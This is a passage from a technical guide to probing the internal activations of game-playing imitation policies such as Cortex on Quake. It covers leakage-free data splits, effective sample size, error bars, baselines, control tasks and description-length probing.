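Human recordings are closest to what the policy saw in training. In chess or Go, the recorded moves are enough to produce the labels, but video recordings may have none. Cortex learned from the Pixels2Play collection. Yue and colleagues, who describe an earlier stage of that project, recorded play without modifying the games. Such recordings contain the screen and the key presses but not the player's coordinates, so labelled human data for Quake would probably require people to play again on a version that exports the game state.

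The policy's own play reaches different states from human play, because a small mistake leads to a situation that demonstrators rarely got into, where the policy has fewer examples to imitate and makes further mistakes. Of 40 Cortex episodes on Quake's first level, 33 ended in death, and Malyshau repeatedly saw the policy fixate on nearby walls and water. We therefore expect a label such as "facing a wall" to be more common in this data than in human play. None of the 40 episodes touched a landmark beyond the tenth of 15, so a position probe trained on them would have no examples from the last rooms. Starting some episodes from saved games further into the level, as Malyshau did in a separate test, is a practical way to collect those examples.

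When actions are random, the states a policy encounters no longer depend on its choices. Allchin measured the effect in small recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation, to steer a hidden machine using the symbols it emitted. In one task, the machine's state was the remainder after dividing a growing binary number by five. Allchin scored the probes by recovery, meaning how much of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state they achieved. For the same frozen networks, recovery was 0.48 on their own play and 0.26 on random play.

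A network that steers well keeps the machine in some states more than others, which can make the state easier to predict. The networks still visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the main difference was in how often each state occurred. Of 153 such machines, 106 had a recovery below 0.5 on the networks' own play. On random play, 102 of these were still below 0.5, along with ten others. The choice of play therefore changed some individual results a great deal, but only slightly changed the number of machines below 0.5.

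The score on the policy's own play is the relevant one for explaining its behaviour, because it covers the situations the policy actually gets into. Random play is a harder test of whether the policy tracks a feature everywhere. It may be too hard for an imitation policy, since random key presses in Quake would produce long stretches of play unlike anything in the training data, and a low score there might not mean a low score in normal play. Resampling the data so that every label is equally common in each source would remove one cause of the difference between the two scores. Any remaining difference is more likely to be due to the policy or the kinds of situation involved.

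Training the probe on one source and testing it on another is also informative. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a probe only on successful demonstrations. It still predicted the remaining share of the task with an $R^2$ of 0.83 on the robot's own successful attempts, so it did not depend on the demonstrators' exact movements.

For screen-based policies, the images can differ between sources. Yue and colleagues traced a large mismatch between training and live play to video compression and to two programs that resized images differently. If human frames are compressed and live frames are not, a probe may lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the game. Both should go through the same processing before they reach the policy.

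### Previous actions in the input

Some policies receive their recent actions along with the screen, so a probe can predict certain labels from those actions. If the input includes the forward key, for example, a probe can predict "the player is moving" without any information from the picture. With a long history, adding up past movements gives a rough estimate of how far the player has travelled. Training a second probe on the previous actions alone shows how much of the score they can explain, and this only requires the program to store them.

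Previous actions in the policy's input also complicate the comparison between human recordings and the policy's own play. The human chose them in the recordings and the policy sampled them in its own play, so they differ between the two sources, as the states do. Cortex receives no previous actions, and Yue and colleagues hid them from their policy because it tended to copy them.

### How much storage this takes

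At 2 bytes per number, saving Cortex's 164 token vectors, of 384 numbers each, after all six blocks takes

$$164 \times 384 \times 6 \times 2 = 755{,}712 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.76 MB per decision. Twenty episodes of two minutes contain at most 24,000 decisions, for a total of about 18 GB. Saving only the summary token of the newest frame after each block reduces this to about 111 MB. One of Malyshau's variants uses all 1,000 patches of each frame and so has 4,004 tokens, for which the full recording would take about 443 GB.

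A good compromise for Cortex is to save the 41 vectors that the frozen image network produces for each new frame, which takes only 0.76 GB for the whole set. Since Cortex has no memory beyond its four frames, the researcher can rebuild each input from these vectors and rerun the six blocks whenever she wants activations from another site or token. She should use the same numerical precision as the original run and check a few rebuilt activations against saved ones. Recording every fifth decision would cut storage by a further factor of five, and the probe would lose much less than four fifths of its information because neighbouring frames are so alike.

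## Splitting the data without leakage

A probe's score is evidence only if it comes from data that the probe did not train on. Shuffling all the samples and setting 20% aside for testing, the usual way to get such data, fails for frames of a game because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. After a random 80/20 split, a test frame has a 96% chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) of having at least one of its two direct neighbours in the training set. In Cortex, consecutive inputs even share three of their four frames. A probe can therefore score well by giving each test frame the label of the training frames it most resembles, even if it would not work on a new game.

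Leakage occurs when the training and test data share information that would not be available for new play. It usually makes the test score too high. The standard remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all the samples from one episode, player or map in the same set.

### How much independent data there is

Take 20 episodes of 1,200 frames, or two minutes each at Cortex's ten decisions per second. (Real Cortex episodes are often shorter, because the player dies.) Suppose that the values of a feature in neighbouring frames have a correlation of $\rho = 0.99$. For estimating the feature's average, the $n = 24{,}000$ frames are then worth only about

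$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 24{,}000 \times \frac{0.01}{1.99} \approx 121$$

independent ones, or six per episode. This number is called the effective sample size. The value of 0.99 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it: a correlation of 0.9 would give 1,263.

The formula assumes that the correlation between frames $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, that the feature's mean and variance are constant, and that the recording is long compared with the time the correlation takes to fade. With $\rho = 0.999$ the last assumption fails, and the formula gives 12 independent frames, although 20 independent episodes must contain at least 20. With $\rho = 0.99$ the error is modest, since the formula gives 121 and summing the correlations exactly within each episode gives about 132.

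Games often violate the other assumptions too. A player who moves from a corridor to a courtyard meets a different mix of enemies, so the average changes along the route. The formula also applies to the average of one quantity, but the uncertainty in a probe's accuracy depends on how its errors cluster in time. The figure of 121 is therefore only a rough indication that the data contain hundreds of independent examples at most, not tens of thousands.

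### What each split tests

The right split depends on where the probe is supposed to work.

| Split | What stays on one side | What a good test score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Single frames | The probe can fill gaps between frames it trained on |
| Time block with a gap | A continuous stretch of play | It works at other times in the same episodes |
| Episode | One run, from start to end | It works on new runs in the same setting |
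| Player | All recordings of one person | It works on people it never saw |
| Map or world seed | All play on one level or generated world | It works in new places |

A time-block split needs a gap at each boundary because neighbouring frames are correlated. At $\rho = 0.99$, the correlation takes about 300 frames to fall below 0.05, so each gap would remove 30 seconds of a two-minute episode. The policy's memory also sets a minimum gap. Cortex needs three frames to keep the inputs on either side from sharing a frame, and P2P-150M needs about 200, the length of its cache. A recurrent policy can carry information from the start of an episode, so no gap is certain to be long enough.

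Time blocks have a further drawback in games where the player follows a route. If the probe is trained on the first minute of each episode and tested on the second, the test data will include rooms that were not in its training data. A low score could then mean that the policy represents those rooms differently, or just that the probe was not trained on them.

Splitting by episode is the sensible default, but the test episodes can still closely resemble the training episodes. Malyshau ran two batches of 20 Cortex episodes from the start of the level E1M1, and all 40 reached the areas around the first door, the button room and the descent behind the gate. A test episode therefore passes the same walls as the training episodes, from similar angles. A high score for the player's position would show that the probe can recognise places along a route from its training data during a new run. Testing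 whether it can locate the player elsewhere would require holding out part of the map.

Each batch combined four parallel lanes with five random seeds. If two lanes with the same seed made the same random choices, they would produce copies of one episode. Copies are easy to find by comparing the recorded paths, and they should go on the same side of the split.

Holding out some episodes may barely change the result when all the episodes share the same surroundings. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on recorded movements through two simulated rooms to estimate how many steps apart two situations are. A controller uses these estimates to steer an agent to a goal. The agent succeeded in 97.0% of trials when the network trained on all the recordings, and in 96.7% when it trained without the 193 episodes that supplied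 the trials' starts and goals. The exclusion probably mattered so little because the remaining episodes covered the same two rooms. However, rotating the wall between the rooms revealed limits in the method that excluding episodes had not.

A map split for Cortex would have little data. Malyshau ran five episodes on each of two further levels, and the player died in all ten, after a median of 25 seconds on one level and 14 on the other, which leaves roughly a thousand frames per level. A map split also rules out coordinates as labels, since each map needs its own position probe. In games with generated worlds, the equivalent of a map split is a split by the seed that generates the world. A separate seed controls how the policy samples its actions, and changing only that one gives a new episode in the same world.

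Splitting by player applies to human recordings, and it is awkward in two-player games because each game involves two people. The clean solution is to choose the test players first, test only on games between them, and discard games that pair a test player with a training player. If 10% of players are in the test group and opponents meet at random, this leaves 1% of games for testing and 81% for training, and discards the other 18%.

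### Labels that never change within an episode

Leakage can inflate a probe's score the most when a label stays constant through an episode, because the probe can then predict the label just by recognising the episode.

A coin shows how bad this can get. The researcher flips it once for each of the 20 episodes and labels all the frames of that episode heads or tails. The label has nothing to do with the game, so the policy cannot represent it. Now let $\bar h_e$ be the average activation vector of episode $e$, and let $y_e$ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A linear probe fits all 20 averages perfectly if it satisfies

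$$w \cdot \bar h_e + b = y_e \quad \text{for } e = 1, \dots, 20$$

Cortex's vectors have 384 numbers, so there are 385 unknowns and only 20 equations. A solution exists for every possible outcome of the flips as long as none of the averages is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. Real activations would almost always meet this condition.

Each episode's frames form a cluster, not a single point. Under a frame split, the probe's score on the coin approaches 100% if these clusters are small compared with the distances between them. Human recordings may come close to this, because each player's screen has its own brightness, resolution and compression. Cortex episodes that begin at the start of E1M1 overlap more, especially in the first seconds, when they all show the same view.

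Under an episode split, the probe's expected score is exactly 50% whatever it has learned, because the coin for a test episode is independent of everything in the training data.

This makes the coin flip a good test of the whole pipeline. The researcher replaces the real labels with coin flips and reruns everything. A high score under the frame split confirms that the episodes are recognisable, so the test can detect leakage. Accuracy under the episode split should then average 50%. If it averages 60%, information is crossing the split somewhere, perhaps because the program groups frames by file and some episodes span two files.

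The average matters because a test set of four episodes has 4,800 frames but only four independent labels. If the probe gives the same answer throughout each episode, it will get all four right by chance one time in 16, and its score will have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Repeating the test with 100 new sets of coin flips reduces the standard error of the average to 2.5 points.

The flips should also be independent of each other. Suppose the researcher instead assigns exactly ten heads and ten tails, and holds out one episode at a time. When the held-out episode is heads, the training set contains nine heads and ten tails, and the reverse is true for tails. A probe that predicted the more common label in its training set would score 0%, even if the pipeline had no fault.

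The test only detects leaks between frames that share a coin flip. If the same episode appears twice under different names, each copy gets its own flip and the average score stays at 50%. A researcher can test whether a probe recognises players across episodes by flipping one coin per player and still splitting the data by episode. If the score is above 50%, the data must be split by player when probing for a label such as skill.

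The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn about real labels of this kind. With 20 episodes, it makes sense to rotate the test set so that each episode is used for testing once, which gives 20 test labels instead of four. If the two answers are equally common, guessing gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so even 75% accuracy would be only fairly convincing.

A milder version of the problem remains even when the data is split correctly by episode. A label such as "low on health" changes within an episode, but it is more common in the episodes of weak players. A probe could therefore beat chance on new episodes by detecting weak play rather than health. Comparing frames within the same held-out episode rules out this explanation, since the player is the same in every frame.

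Kirin (2026) made a comparison of this kind for language models in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A probe on the early stages of a model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be correct, but it might only have been detecting hard questions. On a further set of questions, the model's confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. However, when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty alone cannot explain.

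### Positions that recur across board games

Board games have fewer samples per episode than video games, but the samples overlap just as much. An ordinary chess move changes the contents of two of the 64 squares, and castling changes four. If the probe predicts what stands on each square, nearly all the labels stay the same from one position to the next. Splitting by position, as in the probing of Maia-2, puts these near-identical positions in both the training and test sets. A label such as "White won the game" is the same for every position in a game, as with the coin.

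Splitting by game solves this, but thousands of games begin with the same moves. If a training game and a test game share their first ten moves, a policy that reads the move list computes identical activations for both up to that point, so the test set contains exact copies of training samples. Games can also reach the same position through different move orders, which chess players call a transposition. For example, the board may end up the same whether White advances the d-pawn or the c-pawn first.

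Whether two positions count as copies depends on the policy's input. If the policy sees only the current board, games that reach the same position by different move orders produce the same activations there, so the researcher should remove test positions that also occur in the training games. The comparison should include the side to move and castling rights but ignore move counters unless the policy receives them. If the policy reads the move list, the activations may differ even though the board labels match. Removing transpositions is then a stricter choice, which rules out the possibility that the probe has learned about those particular positions.

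Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, dealt with a similar problem in number sequences. In their simplest case, a fixed rule computes each number from the two before it. If the rule is to add them, 13 and 21 are always followed by 34, so a model that has seen this in one sequence can continue any other sequence with that pair from memory. Separating whole sequences would therefore not be enough, so they also made sure that no run of numbers long enough to determine the next one appeared in both the training and the test sequences.

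Two chess games that reach the same position can continue differently, but any label that a rules library computes from the board will be the same in both. Most probes predict labels of this kind, so a position that appears in both the training and test sets leaks its label. Removing duplicates still leaves many similar positions from the same opening. To test whether a probe works in unfamiliar openings, the researcher has to hold out entire openings, much as the Othello-GPT experiments withheld some openings from the network itself.

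### Leaks outside the split

The test data can influence the result even when the split is right. Before fitting a probe, researchers often rescale each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They may also compress the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. If these steps use all the data, the probe's inputs depend on the test episodes. The effect of simple rescaling is usually small, and researchers can easily avoid it by computing the mean and standard deviation on the training episodes and applying them unchanged to the rest. Copying rare examples to balance the classes is more dangerous. If it happens before the split, copies of the same frame can end up on both sides. The coin flip will not reveal a problem with the rescaling, because rescaling doesn't use the labels.

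Choosing a layer is a larger risk. A researcher who probes all six of Cortex's blocks and reports the best test score has used the test labels to choose the layer. Suppose the label is the coin flip, the test set has four episodes, each probe gives one answer per episode, and the six scores are independent. The best of the six scores will then average about 80%, even though the label is random. Real layers resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but it would not vanish.

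The choice of layer can decide what a study concludes. Yen's *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained probes to detect when a text contradicts what a language model remembers, then applied them to a related task. On one version of that task, the probes scored 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random direction in the activations could also score above 0.9 there by luck, so the highest score would have been a poor basis for choosing a layer.

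The remedy is to split the episodes into three groups, for instance 12 to train the probes, four to choose the layer and settings, and four to test the final choice once. With so few episodes, it is better to rotate the test group and repeat the whole selection process in each round. Kirin chose the probe's settings similarly, by cross-validation grouped by question that excluded the test questions.

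The probe's data may overlap with the policy's training data. A policy may process games it was trained on differently from new ones, so a probe's score on those games might not hold for new games. The overlap does not leak the probe's labels, because the policy was not trained on them. Researchers can avoid this overlap by using games the policy plays itself, or human recordings left out of its training.

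Cortex shows why the held-out data must be whole games. Malyshau trained it on only 3.27% of the available four-frame windows, but these came from all over the training recordings, about one for every three seconds of play, so most of the unused windows are close to one that Cortex trained on. The safe choice is the 342 recordings that Malyshau held out in full, though even these may include players who also appear in the training set.

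### Error bars from whole episodes

The number of frames is a poor guide to how precise a score is. Bootstrapping by episode gives a better estimate of precision. The researcher randomly draws as many episodes as the test data contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She computes the probe's score on all the frames of the drawn episodes, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

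Suppose a probe is right on 80% of frames across 20 test episodes of 1,200 frames each, and its accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 80 ± 6.6 points. Treating the 24,000 frames as independent would give 80 ± 0.5, which is 13 times too narrow.

The correction matters less when groups are small. Yen compared the two methods on data where 67 positive examples came from 63 people. Resampling by person gave an interval of 0.866–0.939, and resampling single examples gave nearly the same one, 0.863–0.940, because hardly anyone contributed more than one example. The correction matters more for a dataset of twenty games with 1,200 frames each.

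With four test episodes, even the bootstrap is unreliable. Resampling them can produce only 35 different combinations, and none includes a kind of episode that was missing from the original four. Listing the four scores is more informative. If episodes differ in length, the researcher should also say whether each frame or each episode counts equally, because an episode that ends in an early death has little influence on the result when frames count equally.

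A researcher comparing two probes should score both on the same resampled episodes and compute the difference in their scores. Some episodes are harder for every probe, and taking the difference largely cancels this variation. The resulting interval is still computed with the trained probes held fixed. Retraining them on other episodes would show how much the result depends on the training data.

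### How much the choice of split changes the score

None of the measurements below comes from an imitation-learned game policy, so they indicate what can happen but may not match what a study of Cortex or Maia would find.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found that the way the data was split had a small effect in most cases. They gave six language models long sequences of letters from 40 random processes with hidden states, and trained linear probes to predict the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Each probe trained on 1,000 positions. The median $R^2$ at the best layer was 0.986 when these positions were selected at random from the same stretch of text as the test positions, 0.970 when the probe trained on one continuous block and was tested on the text after it, and 0.976 when it was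 tested on a different sequence.

These small differences roughly double the share of variance that the probe fails to explain, from 1.4% with the random split to 3.0% with the block split. The effect was much larger for one process whose hidden state changes very slowly. In one model, the random split gave 0.88, the block split 0.64 and the new sequence 0.74. When the state changes slowly, random test positions are more like their neighbours in the training set, as with frames of a game.

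The block split gave a lower score than a completely new sequence, so a split that sounds stricter isn't always harder. Balcells and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a continuous block from such a slow process covers only part of the range of possible states. If so, some of the drop from 0.88 to 0.64 comes from poorer training data rather than from removing leakage. A probe trained on the first minute of Quake and tested on the next would have the same problem.

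In work on images, holding out later frames removed only part of the leakage. In *The frame-level leakage trap*, Woo (2026) trained complete networks, not probes, to separate surface colours from lighting in frames of an animated film. The surface score (higher is better) was 17.65 decibels with a random split of frames, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when they came from new scenes. The drop from the random split to the scene split corresponds to an error about 40% larger. Testing on later frames accounts for only a quarter of that drop, because the characters, materials and lights stay the same throughout a scene. An episode split on a single Quake map may have the same weakness, since every episode has the same walls.

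Woo found similar gaps with three network designs. In a less controlled comparison with longer training, the gap was about 13 decibels, which suggests that leakage helps more when a model has more opportunity to memorise. Scores also varied more between runs when the test scenes were new. For the lighting, the standard deviation rose from 0.34 decibels with the random split to 2.09 with the scene split, which had only about five test scenes.

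Leakage can also lower a score. Yen's data contained each question twice, once with a text that agreed with the model's memory and once with a text that contradicted it. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The test example then closely resembled a training example with the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56.

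The same thing could happen in a game if a researcher built matched pairs, for example by loading one saved game twice, once with a door open and once with it closed. The researcher would have to keep each pair on the same side of the split. A random split of ordinary frames would more likely produce the opposite error, because neighbouring frames usually have the same label. The error varies widely in size and can also vary in direction, so no standard correction works for a leaky score. The researcher has to split the data again and retrain the probe.

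## Fitting the probe and judging its score

Fitting a probe is quick and routine once the episodes are split into training, validation and test sets. Interpreting its score takes more work, because the score means little unless it is compared with those of other predictors on the same data.

### Linear probes and their penalties

The kind of label decides the kind of probe. For a label with several classes, such as what stands on a square, a softmax probe gives class $k$ the probability

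$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector. A yes-or-no label needs only one set of weights, and the formula reduces to a logistic probe:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training either probe means minimising the average negative log-probability of the true label, the same loss that behavioural cloning applies to actions. For a quantity such as a map coordinate, a ridge probe predicts $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$ and minimises

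$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term is a regularisation penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. Softmax and logistic probes can use the same penalty, often called weight decay. A probe on Cortex has 384 weights per answer, and 20 episodes may contain only a few hundred independent examples, so an unpenalised probe could fit a lot of noise.

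The ridge penalty shrinks the probe's weights most along directions in which the activations vary least. If $s^2$ is the sum of the squared, centred activations along one principal direction of the training data, ridge multiplies the unpenalised weight for that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 100$, it halves the weight where $s^2 = 100$ and reduces it by about 1% where $s^2 = 10{,}000$. The same $\lambda$ can therefore shrink the weights heavily for one layer and barely change them for another, so researchers should rescale the activations and choose $\lambda$ separately for each layer.

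Researchers choose a probe's settings by trying several values and keeping those that do best on the validation set. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* divided 4,000 independent games into 65% for training, 15% for validation and 20% for testing. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, the search covered 648 combinations of layer, weight decay and other training settings. The best layer depended on the label. It was layer 10 for the opponent's strategy and layer 60 for the simplest version of the opponent's type.

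Each layer needs its own probe, because a direction that encodes an enemy in block 2 may encode something else in block 5. Plotting the scores by layer shows where the feature becomes easy to read. In DIAMOND, an Atari world model that Zhang probed, a linear probe's score for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout peaked at an $R^2$ of 0.81 in the middle of the network and fell in the later stages.

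### What a nonlinear probe adds

The fall in DIAMOND's later stages did not mean that the network had lost the ball. At one of them, the linear probe scored −0.27 and a small nonlinear probe scored 0.91. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer has the form

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a quantity, the softmax is left out. Zhang attributes the gap to DIAMOND's skip connections, which feed information from early stages directly into late ones and mix it there in a nonlinear way.

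A nonlinear probe is worth adding when the linear probe does badly, to test whether the feature is missing or just has a different form. It needs the same baselines as the linear probe. If the probe's hidden layer helps as much on an untrained network, the probe is probably doing the computation itself. On Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues found that the hidden layer helped greatly on the trained network and hardly at all on an untrained one. Even then, the nonlinear probe's advantage was partly due to the labels, since linear probes did well once Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled the discs "mine" and "yours". It therefore makes sense to try another form of the label before concluding that a policy represents something nonlinearly.

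In the study of strategic games, the opponent's type became progressively harder to infer, first from two stated strategies, then from strategies that depended on the colour of the round, and finally from payoffs alone. The accuracy of the linear probe and of a probe with two hidden layers fell in the same way, so the linear probe's simplicity can't fully explain its decline.

### Matching the score to the label

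Suppose that an enemy is visible in 6% of frames. A probe that always answers "no" is right 94% of the time, so 97% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Recovery, the measure that Allchin used, corrects for this:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority rate}}{1 - \text{majority rate}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.94}{1 - 0.94} = 0.5$$

The probe achieves half of the possible improvement, but recovery still hides what kind of mistakes it makes. Here are three probes tested on 1,000 frames, 60 of which show an enemy:

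| Probe | Enemy frames found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recovery | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 0 of 940 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 60 of 60 | 30 of 940 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| C | 54 of 60 | 94 of 940 | 90% | −0.67 | 0.90 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no label, however rare one answer is. Probes A and B have the same recovery, although A misses half the enemies and B misses none. Probe C is right on 90% of both kinds of frame, but its plain accuracy is lower than that of always answering "no". Reporting recovery and balanced accuracy together, as Allchin does, avoids both problems.

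Much of C's poor performance may come from its threshold for predicting "yes". The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen frame with an enemy higher than a randomly chosen frame without one, so chance is 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing layers, but it can make a probe for a rare feature look better than it is. For example, it doesn't show that only 54 of C's 148 "yes" predictions are correct.

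For quantities, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label in the test data. One cause of a negative score is a difference between the training and test episodes. If a probe has learned nothing and always predicts the training average, but the test positions average 300 units away from it with a standard deviation of 200, then

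$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{200^2 + 300^2}{200^2} = -2.25$$

Overfitting is the other common cause. Suppose we train an unpenalised probe with $p$ weights on $n$ independent examples whose labels are unrelated to the activations. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe's expected $R^2$ on new data is about $-p/(n-p-1)$. For Cortex's 384 activations, that is −3.3 with 500 examples and −0.02 with 20,000. A heavy enough penalty would bring both close to zero.

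In Zhang's Breakout data, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5 for all four variables. This suggests that the fixed penalty was too weak to prevent overfitting, which may also have lowered other negative scores in that study, including the one for the ball on raw pixels. Scores of −0.5 and −1.3 both mean that the probe found nothing usable, so the lower score is not evidence that less information was present.

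$R^2$ also depends on how much the label varies. If positions have a standard deviation of 500 units, a position probe with an $R^2$ of 0.96 has a typical error of $500\sqrt{1-0.96} = 100$ units. In a single room where the standard deviation is 100 units, the same error gives an $R^2$ of zero. It therefore helps to also report the error in the game's units: map units for position, degrees for heading, rating points for skill. A player running at the speed assumed earlier covers 100 units in about a third of a second.

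### What each baseline rules out

Comparing the probe's score with the majority baseline shows whether the score comes only from an unbalanced label. For a quantity, the equivalent baseline always predicts the training average.

A probe on the raw input checks whether the feature was readable from the start. It should be the same kind of probe as the main one, but it needs its own regularization penalty, because a screen contains far more numbers than a layer, which makes overfitting easier.

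For the untrained network, which shows what the architecture contributes without training, several random initialisations are better than one, since their scores vary.

A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should do no better than the majority baseline, and a higher score points to a bug or a leak. Shuffling labels frame by frame can't reveal whether the probe recognises episodes, so the coin-flip test gives all frames of an episode the same random label.

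A probe on a game-playing policy can also score well by picking up simpler values that predict the feature. On Cortex's usual route through E1M1, for example, the time since the start roughly predicts the player's position. The score on the screen or the last action can predict other features. A second probe, trained only on these values, measures how well they predict the feature. It should be flexible, for example with a separate prediction for each ten-second interval, because position doesn't change steadily with time. If it scores nearly as well as the probe on the activations, the researcher can't tell whether the policy represents position or only progress through the level.

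*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a stricter test, developed for language models. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat the control, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one of the two models tested and 0.26 for the other.

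A version for games could give each episode another episode's whole label sequence, matched by time since the start. This would preserve the effect of elapsed time and the slow changes within an episode, which shuffling frame by frame would destroy.

### Observations alone against activations

In the study of strategic games, Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games with two actions, A and B. The linear predictor was trained on observable features from Llama's prompt: the actions and payoffs of all previous rounds, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the possible opponents' strategies or payoffs. It used the same data splits and tuning as the activation probe. The predictor nearly matched the probe for the opponent's strategy but stayed at chance for the opponent's type and the Nash equilibrium. The way the three labels are calculated explains the difference.

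The opponent's strategy is the probability that the opponent plays A. The share of rounds in which the opponent played A estimates this probability well, and over a fixed number of rounds, that share is a weighted sum of the observed actions.

For the Nash equilibrium, the study used games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the first player receives $a$ or $b$ for playing A and $c$ or $d$ for playing B, depending on whether the second player chooses A or B. If neither player has a single best action, the first player's equilibrium probability of playing A is

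$$\frac{d - c}{a - b - c + d}$$

No weighted sum of the four payoffs equals this ratio in general. For the opponent's type, the predictor had to choose between two candidates. If type 1 plays A with probability $q_1$ and type 2 with probability $q_2$, then after $n_A$ plays of A and $n_B$ of B, the evidence for type 1 is

$$n_A \log\frac{q_1}{q_2} + n_B \log\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_2}$$

Each term multiplies a count by a function of the stated strategies, so a weighted sum can't reproduce it either.

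These results are good evidence that the model's layers transform the observations into a form that makes the answers easier to read. A nonlinear predictor could still learn both formulas directly from the observations. Showing that training produced this transformation would also require comparing the model with an untrained copy.

### Control tasks and selectivity

None of these baselines directly measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's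 accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real labels but much better at memorising the control.

Reducing the probe's hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also help, although the right setting was hard to find. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not help consistently.

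Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on both the real and control tasks.

A control task needs something that recurs in both the training and the test data, as words do. For a policy that reads chess or Othello moves, this could be the latest move. No frame of Quake recurs exactly, so a researcher could instead divide the map into small cells and assign each a random answer. This control would suit a label such as "enemy visible", which a probe could partly predict by memorising rooms.

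The Quake example also shows a weakness of control tasks. A high control score would partly reflect how well the policy represents the player's location, not just how well the probe memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that probes a language model through prompts instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

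Low selectivity is best treated as a reason for doubt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it to mean that we can't tell what the probe has relied on, which is a weaker claim than saying the feature is absent.

### Counting bits as well as right answers

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this difference into a score. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with all the labels sent so far until none are left. With $n$ labels from $K$ classes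 and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total number of bits is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of a probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A feature that the probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. One that it has to memorise gives a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

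On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for the random control labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The real labels had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control labels, which correctly reflects their greater regularity. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On the first layer above the input, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

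The study of strategic games divided the length of a plain code, which treats all answers as equally likely, by the length of the probe's code. For the opponent's type, this compression ratio was about 1 in the early layers and peaked at 1.85 in Llama, 1.82 in Qwen3 32B and 1.20 in gpt-oss 20B.

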